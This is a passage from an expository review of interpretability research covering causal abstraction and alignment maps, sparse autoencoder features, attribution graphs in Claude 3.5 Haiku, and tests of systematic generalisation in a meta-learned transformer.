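Suppose we guess that h₁ holds a and h₂ holds b. We run the network on (0, 1), which gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, then replace h₁ with 0.60, its value from a run on (1, 1). If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1. But h₁ + h₂ is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the guess fails the test.

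The guess was wrong because the hidden layer holds the point (a, b) rotated by 20°. If we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are a and b. Swapping the first coordinate now changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating the result by 20° sets the hidden units to 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm passes the test once we look for its variables along the right directions.

With many hidden units, nobody can guess the rotation, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues search for it using distributed alignment search. They start with an arbitrary rotation and make many swaps. In each swap, they rotate the hidden vector, replace a few of its coordinates with those from another input, rotate it back and run the rest of the network. They then adjust the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's more often.

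Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality until it solved the task perfectly. According to *Causal Abstraction*, looking at the weights of such a network gives no insight into whether it runs the algorithm. Treating groups of units as the algorithm's variables didn't yield a perfect match. But after they rotated a hidden layer, interchange accuracy was 100% for the algorithm that first checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. They conclude that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm" and that it differs from the algorithm only in implementation.

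They also got 100% interchange accuracy in a second experiment, but interpreted it differently. A language model had to judge whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word. For example, "dog" implies "mammal". The algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and the search found a part of the model that behaved exactly like this variable. But that part could be split into one representation of the first word and another of the second, so the model seemed to be storing the two words at that point and not yet the relation between them. In the equality network, the representation of "same" couldn't be split up like this. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore didn't distinguish a model that had already computed a relation from one that was still storing the inputs needed to compute it.

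### Rocks, walls and alignment maps

Philosophers worried about such tests long before anyone applied them to trained networks. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that they follow one another in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes implementation trivial.

For example, suppose a rock passes through three slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun, and a simple machine goes from state X to state Y and back to X. If we label the rock's first and third states "X" and its second "Y", the rock has run the machine. Putnam concluded that ordinary objects implement every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states), and Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

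The labels cover only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if it had started in another state. Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter account, which requires a system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations among them. Causal abstraction is a more exact version of this idea, and a rock with three labels would fail to meet its requirements.

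Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem comes back if we allow any alignment map at all. They make five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs one after another, as one could with all finite strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
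3. For every layer and every possible output, there are activations in that layer that would lead to that output.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Its variables can each have a neuron, in an order that respects the order of the steps, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map under which the network passes every interchange test. Sutter and colleagues write "any algorithm", but the algorithm must give the same answers as the network, or it would fail before any swaps took place. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

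The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with hierarchical equality. Because every input produces distinct activations, an alignment map can recover the input from them. It can then calculate B₁ and B₂ for that input and store them in two coordinates, with a record of the input in the spare one. Suppose an experimenter replaces B₁ with its value from another input. B₁ may no longer agree with the record, so the new combination may never occur when the network runs normally. The map's designer can therefore translate that combination back into almost any activations, and can choose ones that make the network output what the algorithm would. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

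The network then passes every test, even though the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm's computation. Like the labels on the rock, the map was chosen to fit, although unlike them it also covers what would happen under interventions. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

### Perfect scores for untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They used indirect object identification, the task on which Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia. In this task, a model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana".

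The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. If A and B stand for the first two names, the order is ABAB when A gives something and ABBA when B does. The algorithm answers B in the first case and A in the second. The sentence about the mango is an ABBA case, so the answer is Juana. If a model runs this algorithm, copying in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence should make it answer "Kristi" instead.

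Sutter and colleagues applied the test to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. For the alignment map, they used a reversible neural network, which can also run backwards, and applied it to the middle layer. Interchange accuracy reached 100% for untrained models of every size.

These untrained models can't identify indirect objects or do anything else useful with language. They don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They also don't implement the algorithm under the original definition, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes. *Causal Abstraction* notes that if the base and the source are the same input, interchange accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. In that case the swap changes nothing and the map and its inverse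 cancel out, so the untrained model should have to guess. It gets the right answers only when the swapped-in values differ from the originals.

Researchers can deal with this particular problem by first checking that the model can do the task. But the experiment also shows how much a flexible map can contribute, and the map presumably contributes as much when the model is trained.

Sutter and colleagues got more informative results by following the model with 410 million parameters through training. It starts to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, so we can't tell from its score what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only as training progressed. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Training seems to put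 the order of the names into a form that simpler maps can use.

They found a similar pattern with hierarchical equality. The most complex map reached over 80% on untrained networks. In trained networks, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear maps did well at all three. A researcher using linear maps would therefore say that the two equalities are hard to find by the third layer, and one using non-linear maps would disagree.

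Geiger, Harding and Icard play down the practical danger. They report that Sutter and colleagues had striking difficulty finding suitable maps, and that even multilayer reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object into a variable and then does the rest in a single step. Its interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and further experiments suggested that the maps were too small. But the maps for the other two equality algorithms, and for indirect object identification, were easy enough to learn.

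### Several explanations that all pass

Problems can arise even without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

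There are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways to identify the algorithm a network runs. The first is to look for a circuit that gives the right outputs by itself, and then interpret its neurons. They found many circuits that made no errors, and several interpretations of each circuit consistent with its activations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, each in several places in the network.

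Some of this is harmless. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on, the value will be in both places, and the two findings don't conflict. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few opportunities to tell two algorithms apart. A larger task might separate them. But the perfect match with two different algorithms is a real difficulty, because it means that 100% interchange accuracy doesn't tell us which of them the network runs. (Sparse autoencoders don't give unique results either, as Hu and colleagues note.)

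Two explanations can both be good if they answer different questions or leave out different details, as with Putnam's peg. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the method fixed, so these differences can't account for the rival explanations they found. They consider accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, even if it has rivals. They also discuss stricter criteria for people who think understanding requires a single explanation, and mention a proposal to combine several kinds of evidence.

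### Should we allow only linear maps?

The simplest way to keep Sutter and colleagues' theorem from applying is to allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, which cannot store a table of inputs. Linear maps are also preferable for a separate reason. The next layer of a network begins with a linear operation, so it can easily use information in that form. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they compare brain activity with models.

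But this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which isn't part of causal abstraction and doesn't hold for every network. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences used a code in which a vector's direction gave the symbol and its length gave the position. If the same symbol appeared twice, both positions were stored along the same line. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have missed this code. Large language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes more than one dimension. Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. They also mention a model trained on the board game Othello that at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but other researchers later found a linear representation.

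Even a linear map may itself learn part of the task, since Sutter and colleagues found that interchange accuracy with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Restricting the map to be linear also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. When Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to the XOR network, they assigned variables to sets of neurons without any rotation and still found two algorithms that fitted.

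It is therefore sensible to start with only linear maps, and a positive result with one is better evidence than a positive result with an eight-layer map. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network may not run the algorithm, or it may run it but store the variables in a nonlinear form.

### Should complex maps pay a penalty?

We could allow non-linear maps but count their complexity against them. A one-layer map would then be better evidence than an eight-layer map, even if both scored 100%. This fits what happened as Pythia learned to identify indirect objects.

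It is hard to decide how much an extra layer must improve accuracy to be justified. Researchers had the same argument about probes, the classifiers that predict properties from activations. A powerful probe can memorise the connection between activations and labels, so its success may be weak evidence about the network. Some researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, and others proposed plotting its accuracy against its complexity or preferring the probe with the shortest description. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved. They are drawn to the linear explanation of their own results but say they can't formally justify it.

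Without deciding how much to penalize a map's complexity, we can test the same kind of map on a trained model and an untrained copy. The eight-layer map scores about equally well on both, so its success is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear map scores much better on the trained model, which is some evidence that training did produce it.

Even comparing trained networks with untrained ones can mislead. The trained Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters had lower interchange accuracy than their untrained copies. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training had squeezed these small models' activations into fewer directions, which made the relevant information harder for the map to extract. An untrained network keeps most of the information about its input, but training may discard information that the task doesn't require. A lower score after training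 could therefore mean that the map has less information to use, rather than that the model has moved further from the algorithm.

### Does the account work on new cases?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm if at least one translation makes the two match, but they argue that some true claims of this kind don't explain much.

They illustrate this with a second circuit for hierarchical equality, which has two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D₂. Nothing else in the circuit uses D₁, so changing it alone does not affect the output.

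This doesn't look like the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. But we can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. If the first pair matches, the final answer is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches too, and if it doesn't, the answer is "yes" exactly when the second pair doesn't. So this definition always gives B₂ its correct value. To set B₁ to "different", an experimenter has to hold D₁ at 0 and also replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that looks only at the second pair and answers "yes" if its members differ. With interventions like this, the circuit implements the algorithm perfectly. (A linear map couldn't produce this match, because whether two bits are equal isn't a linear function of them.)

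Many people would deny that the circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. If we only want to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, the translation gives us complete control over that behaviour in terms we understand, and they find it hard to see what else we could demand. But we almost always want more, because we have seen only a sample of the system's behaviour, we may want to know how further training will change it, and the task itself may have no sharp boundaries.

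Their example is a child who has solved hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If we think the child checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". A pair of arrows only has to produce the same internal state for "same" or "different" that a pair of faces did. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the state we took to mean "same" never meant that in general, and at best meant something like "same facial expression".

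We can test alignment maps in the same way. If a map has found the state a model itself uses for the order of names, it should also work on names that weren't used to fit it, because the order doesn't depend on which names are used. When Sutter and colleagues fitted maps on one set of names and tested them on another, interchange accuracy was low. Their maps had worked on new sentences made from familiar names, so the usual practice of holding back some examples wouldn't have revealed the problem. The test examples have to differ from those used for fitting in a way that is relevant to the algorithm.

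There is also some evidence that well-chosen variables help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps. In one task from this line of research, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. The currency, such as Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, doesn't affect the comparison but might lead the model to err. Roughly speaking, models succeeded when they processed the new input with the algorithm they already had. Researchers who had located the algorithm's variables could use them to predict whether a model would succeed better than some other methods could.

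This seems the best of the three replies because it doesn't require us to know in advance how a network stores information. It lets us distrust the eight-layer map because that map failed on new names, and still accept a non-linear map that kept working. It also explains why linear maps have been useful, since a map that closely follows how the network reads its own activations is more likely to work on new inputs.

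Testing an explanation on new inputs doesn't always pick out one algorithm, since two algorithms could make the same predictions for new inputs as well as old ones. Under this test, the strength of an explanation also depends on the range of inputs we want it to cover. A map between the network and the algorithm that works for every English name but not for Japanese ones may be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

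Finally, a failure on new inputs may be due to the network rather than the map. A network trained only on shapes and faces may not have learned to handle arrows, in which case it will give wrong answers however well we understand it. We can't predict when this will happen from an account that fits only the cases where the network succeeds. To do that, we need to know more about how the network works, and especially how it learns, as Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge.

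## Do features explain behaviour or only label it?

The search for an alignment map starts with a proposed algorithm, and for most of what a language model does, nobody has one. Researchers therefore often use a program to break the model's activations into parts. They give the parts names, such as "Albert Einstein" or "rugby", and try to build an explanation out of them. But knowing that a part is active when the text mentions Einstein is far from knowing why the model wrote what it did.

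### How a sparse autoencoder finds its parts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of numbers called latents:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix, b is a fixed vector, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none of them negative. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few latents that remain:

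x̂ = Df + c

Each latent has its own column in D, and that column is a direction in activation space. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions plus the constant c. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is larger when more latents are active or active more strongly, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The list of latents, or dictionary, is usually much longer than the vector. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream, and Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one of its layers. About 40 latents were typically active at a time.

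The loss rewards reconstructing the activations accurately with few active latents. It doesn't measure what the model does with those activations, so a latent can help reconstruct them even if the model never uses it.

Researchers name the latents later, by running a lot of text through the model and collecting the passages where a latent is most active. A person or another language model then describes what the passages have in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains a common way to score such descriptions. A language model reads the description and some passages with marked tokens, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

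A latent is only an entry in a dictionary, and its name is a guess about which feature it corresponds to, if any.

### What it takes to represent a noun

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This short explanation makes three claims:

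- BERT's activations differ between nouns and verbs.
- BERT relies on this difference when it judges grammar.
- BERT's activations stood for "verb" here, although the word was a noun, and this led to the mistake.

Harding gives a criterion for each of them, which she calls information, use and misrepresentation. She presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

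Activations carry information about a property if a classifier trained on them can predict the property for new inputs. A latent whose name gets a high score passes roughly this test.

To test whether a model uses the information, a researcher removes some of it, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the model does worse. Removing it is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it. Harding therefore requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every classifier that could plausibly stand in for those layers, and she suggests counting only small or linear classifiers. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because the same vector carries information about many other properties. For example, to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves", a model may need both the number of each noun and the structure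 of the sentence. If an intervention meant to erase information about number also damages information about structure, a worse result doesn't show that the model was using number.

Misrepresentation occurs when later layers treat the input as having a property it doesn't have. Harding includes this criterion because people use representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so don't belong in a test for whether something is a representation.

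The criterion is useful for judging names, even if a definition may not need it. Suppose a latent called "Arabic text" is also active on Persian, which uses a version of the Arabic script. The model may be mistaking Persian for Arabic, or the latent may stand for the script and have too narrow a name. The same passages activate the latent in both cases, so they can't show which is true, but the model's later behaviour might. If the latent pushes the model to continue Persian sentences in Arabic, the model is making a mistake, but if the model continues in good Persian, the name is probably wrong. If nobody would count anything as a mistake, "Arabic text" is only shorthand for whatever activates the latent.

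This fits Geiger, Harding and Icard's view that what a state represents depends on which algorithm it helps to carry out. Naming a latent only by the inputs that activate it leaves out the evidence about how the network uses it.

### Good names for random networks

Heap and colleagues found that latents can get high scores even in networks that have learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. A language model with 70 billion parameters described and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

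For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Several measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also similar for the two versions. But in the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

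A random network can have latents that are easy to describe because it still starts with the same vector each time it receives the same token. Suppose its input is x = Dz, where z is a list with few non-zero entries that might record which rare words are present. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover z. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were.

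A label like "active on the word 'serendipitous'" could then be accurate even for a random network, but it would describe the text, which the network only passes along in scrambled form.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't deny that the autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but they argue that a high average score isn't evidence of this. A random copy is therefore as useful a control for named latents as an untrained model is for alignment maps.

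### Are latents the network's own units?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's real units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They found evidence against completeness and atomicity.

One test for completeness is to add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if a latent adds new information, and gets worse if it duplicates information already there, because that information then counts twice. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing the activations where this latent was active.

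The sparsity term can also favour combinations of features, so a larger dictionary may do more than add features that a smaller one missed. Say a network represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). A dictionary with only these two directions must use both latents at strength 1. If S(f) is the sum of the strengths, it is 2. A latent for "blue square" with the direction (0.71, 0.71) could rebuild the same vector by itself at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training will favour the combined latent. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary might contain nine latents for the combinations even if the network has only six features.

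Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder rewrote each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The parts of the "Albert Einstein" direction included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

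This doesn't make "scientists" and "German" the network's real units. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts left out much of what distinguished them. It also had its own sparsity constraint and a dictionary size that somebody chose. Leask and colleagues acknowledge they haven't found canonical units or the right size for a dictionary, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task. They studied only two fairly small models.

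Autoencoders with dictionaries of the same size may still learn different latents. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different individual latents, although groups of latents covered much the same subspaces. Claims about a group of directions may therefore be safer than claims about a single latent.

Two dictionaries can differ without either being false, just as one map of Europe can show countries and another provinces. But whether "Einstein" appears in a dictionary depends partly on how large researchers made it, so its presence is weak evidence that the network treats Einstein as a unit.

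### The strong feature hypothesis

According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a network computes can be described in terms of directions, each of which stands for something people can understand in isolation. If so, a complete list of features would fully describe the network. Few researchers explicitly defend the hypothesis, but some plans seem to depend on it, such as making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

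A longer list of features doesn't always bring more understanding. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every passage in the data. It would reconstruct all the activations perfectly, but we would learn only which passage the model was reading.

A network may also have internal variables that don't correspond to anything in its input or output. Ordinary programs, for example, often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had a latent for such a counter, the passages that activated it might seem to have nothing in common. Someone who already knew the algorithm could easily name the latent, but someone trying to learn the algorithm by naming latents wouldn't know what to call it.

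The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that a system acts on it without having any internal state that expresses it. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may prefer a move because the search favoured it, without any state in the program that represents this reason. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a player who looked up an internal statement of how knights move would still need to apply it to the board. If applying each statement required looking up another, the process would never end.

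The same regress affects explanations that appeal to a single feature. Saying that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature is a poor explanation, since we can still ask how the feature recognises Arabic. A feature that only checks for Arabic letters is very different from one that is sensitive to grammar, but people might call both an "Arabic feature".

These objections don't cast doubt on well-supported features, such as the direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing. The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure outside the network, and it isn't clear that language models do anything similar in a single pass. The regress is harder to avoid, because explaining behaviour with a feature also requires describing what activates the feature and what it does next, which means describing a circuit.

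### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic has developed a method for finding circuits of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

They first built a substitute for the model using a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives. The transcoder's latents can therefore replace the MLP's neurons. This transcoder had 30 million latents. Each read from the residual stream at one layer and could contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

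The substitute isn't exact, so for each prompt the researchers added error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output. They also fixed the attention patterns to those of the original model. The substitute then gave the same output as the original on that prompt, and the researchers could calculate how much each latent contributed directly to others. An attribution graph shows the most important of these contributions, from the prompt to the output.

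In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which together with latents for naming a capital activated latents for saying "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both two-step reasoning and a memorised association.

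A graph of a substitute model might misrepresent the original, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in latents for other places also produced the matching capitals, though latents for places that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

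This is much better evidence than a high score for the name "Texas". Many kinds of damage could have made "Austin" less likely, but few would make the model name the capital of California, which is the wrong answer the names predicted. The result also resembles Harding's misrepresentation, since the later layers processed a prompt about Dallas as though Dallas were in California.

The method still leaves a lot unexplained. Nobody can interpret the error terms, which may include important steps. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the heads moved information from one token to another. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. The Dallas case shows that at least some of a language model's answers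 depend on intermediate steps that people can name, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many do.

### What each kind of result licenses

Hu and colleagues use examples from neuroscience to distinguish conclusions that are easily confused. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden intervention seems to disturb other circuits, so its effect does not reliably show what the region itself does.

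Applied to features, their principles come to roughly this:

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A named latent or a classifier tracks a property | The activations carry information about the property | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing the state changes the output | The state matters to the behaviour | What the state does |
| The change has the specific effects that an account predicted, and leaves other things alone | The state has the role that the account gives it | How it works together with other states |
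| Interventions on several states, or on the paths between them, match the account | The parts are organised as the account claims | Whether the same holds for other inputs and networks |
| The organisation recurs across tasks, training runs or models | The account has found something more general than one network's details | Whether a different level of description would do better |

All these conclusions also depend on how researchers measure. The size of a dictionary affects which latents they can name, and the results of activation patching can vary with the replacement activations and scoring method they choose. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of features, neurons or circuits as itself a hypothesis.

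So far, the evidence for Leask and colleagues' "Einstein" latent extends only to the first row. The evidence for the refusal direction extends to the second row and perhaps part of the third. For the Texas latents, it extends to the third, and the graph and its interventions together give some support for the fourth, but only for a narrow kind of prompt.

A feature account goes beyond description at the third row. A name that only summarises the passages that activate a latent adds nothing to our knowledge of how the network behaves. The name helps explain the behaviour once we can use it to predict what the network will do when we change the latent, and the explanation is better if the predictions hold in cases nobody used to choose the name. For example, we could make the same swap from Texas to California in a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the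 latents stand for the state, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles". If the swap works only for capitals, "Texas" is too broad a name for the latents.

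## Do trained networks behave systematically, and would that answer the argument?

Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that being a network would explain systematic behaviour, but they did not deny that a network could behave systematically. It still matters whether networks that learn from examples do so, because otherwise they have no systematic behaviour to explain. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed that a standard transformer could behave systematically after the right training, and that this met Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge.

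### Practising on 100,000 languages

They tested people and networks on a tiny invented language, in which each word stands for a coloured circle or for a way of arranging circles. Here are seven of the fourteen examples from one version:

| Words | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
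| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |

A reader can work out that "wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what is on its left and right. In the examples, "gazzer" appears only by itself, but all ten new test strings combine it with other words. One is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The longer examples show that "kiki" applies last, so it swaps green red green on its left with yellow yellow yellow on its right, and the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green.

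Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 languages of this kind. Each language had four colour words and three function words, with meanings drawn at random. The network received the examples and a query as one input and had to produce the circles. Its weights stayed fixed during the final test, so it could learn what "gazzer" meant only from the examples in its input. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because the network practises learning new languages.

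In the best training run, the network's top-ranked answer was right for every query. Lake and Baroni report an average accuracy of 92.9% over ten runs, while 25 people averaged 80.7%. The same architecture trained only on the fourteen examples got every query wrong in all ten runs, so the network's success depended on the practice.

The main version of the network also made mistakes like people's. This is not very surprising, because Lake and Baroni had paired a fifth of its training queries with the kinds of wrong answer people give, a proportion they chose to match the human error rate. They trained another version, called algebraic, on correct answers only.

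Practice also helped on two standard benchmarks. SCAN asks a model to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, and in one of its tests the model sees "jump" only by itself during training. An ordinary transformer got 99% of the new commands with "jump" wrong, while the meta-trained one got 0.2% wrong. But the meta-trained network failed every time the correct output was longer than any in training. It also failed on all three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark that translates English into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni classify these as failures of productivity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had treated separately from systematicity. Lake and Baroni also concede that meta-learning alone won't let a standard network handle tasks unlike those it practised.

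### The same network on other strings

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the algebraic version, which had generalised best. They kept the examples and changed the query. Using Lake and Baroni's code, they generated 100 random queries and tried each with every assignment of words and colours. The network got 51 queries right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

The 24 are harder to reconcile with a systematic mechanism than the 25, even though the 25 look worse. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that follow from a consistent wrong assumption from erratic ones. A network that had learned the wrong grammar could apply one rule throughout and still get a query wrong under every assignment. But if it gets the same query right when "dax" means yellow and wrong when "dax" means pink, it doesn't seem to be applying one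 rule to both.

Goodale and Mascarenhas modified one of these queries, "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which the network had passed. They replaced the first "gazzer" with a word that the examples do use in combinations, as in "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The network got this right for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46%. The original query is a little easier to pass, because its answer is six green circles and a mistake in their order would not show. But the network had also passed "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", where the order of three colours matters, and that query has the same form as the one it failed.

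Lake suggested to them privately that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. When they shuffled the examples, the number of correct answers rose to 2,785, or 64%. Some of the remaining errors come from reading "zup" as applying to everything after it. This is a possible reading, although the examples only use "zup" with single colour words. Counting that reading as correct would raise the two scores to 70% and 86%. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the improvement from shuffling as another sign of fragility, since the order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean.

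The choice of held-out colour shouldn't matter either. With the examples in a fixed order, accuracy on this query was 62% when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. With shuffled examples, it ranged from 76% for red to 41% for yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of the word for "three times". Every rule in training had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in this range, though less well as the number rose. It couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which just means leaving it alone. When the rule was outside the range, the network couldn't even copy an answer already among its examples. They also trained new versions of the network without any rules that produced four circles. These couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though their training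 included shorter and longer rules.

Length may explain part of this. In the longest queries, a word that repeats a colour eight times gives an answer of eleven circles, and the training included no answers longer than eight. But length can't explain the failures at one and four.

Lake and Baroni had reported seemingly contrary evidence that their network applied 26 rules absent from its training with over 99% accuracy. However, all 26 had the maximum length of eight, so they were new arrangements within a familiar range of lengths. Woydt and colleagues also found that in 179 of the 200 validation languages, the three function rules had already occurred together in training under other names.

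Woydt and colleagues also found three validation languages on which the network got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right. They appear to have used the version trained to make human-like mistakes, which averaged about 95% across the validation languages, so these three are outliers. In the worst of them, only one example used the word for "twice", and the network kept treating it as "three times".

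In that case, the network failed to work out a rule, not to apply one. It also failed on "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", although it had shown on other queries that it could use all three function words. This second failure is closer to the gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, where someone understands one sentence but not another made of the same parts.

### Would people do better?

Lake and Baroni don't seem to have published a reply to either retest. They could reply that people might fail on the new strings too. Their participants saw only the original ten queries, and Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on theirs.

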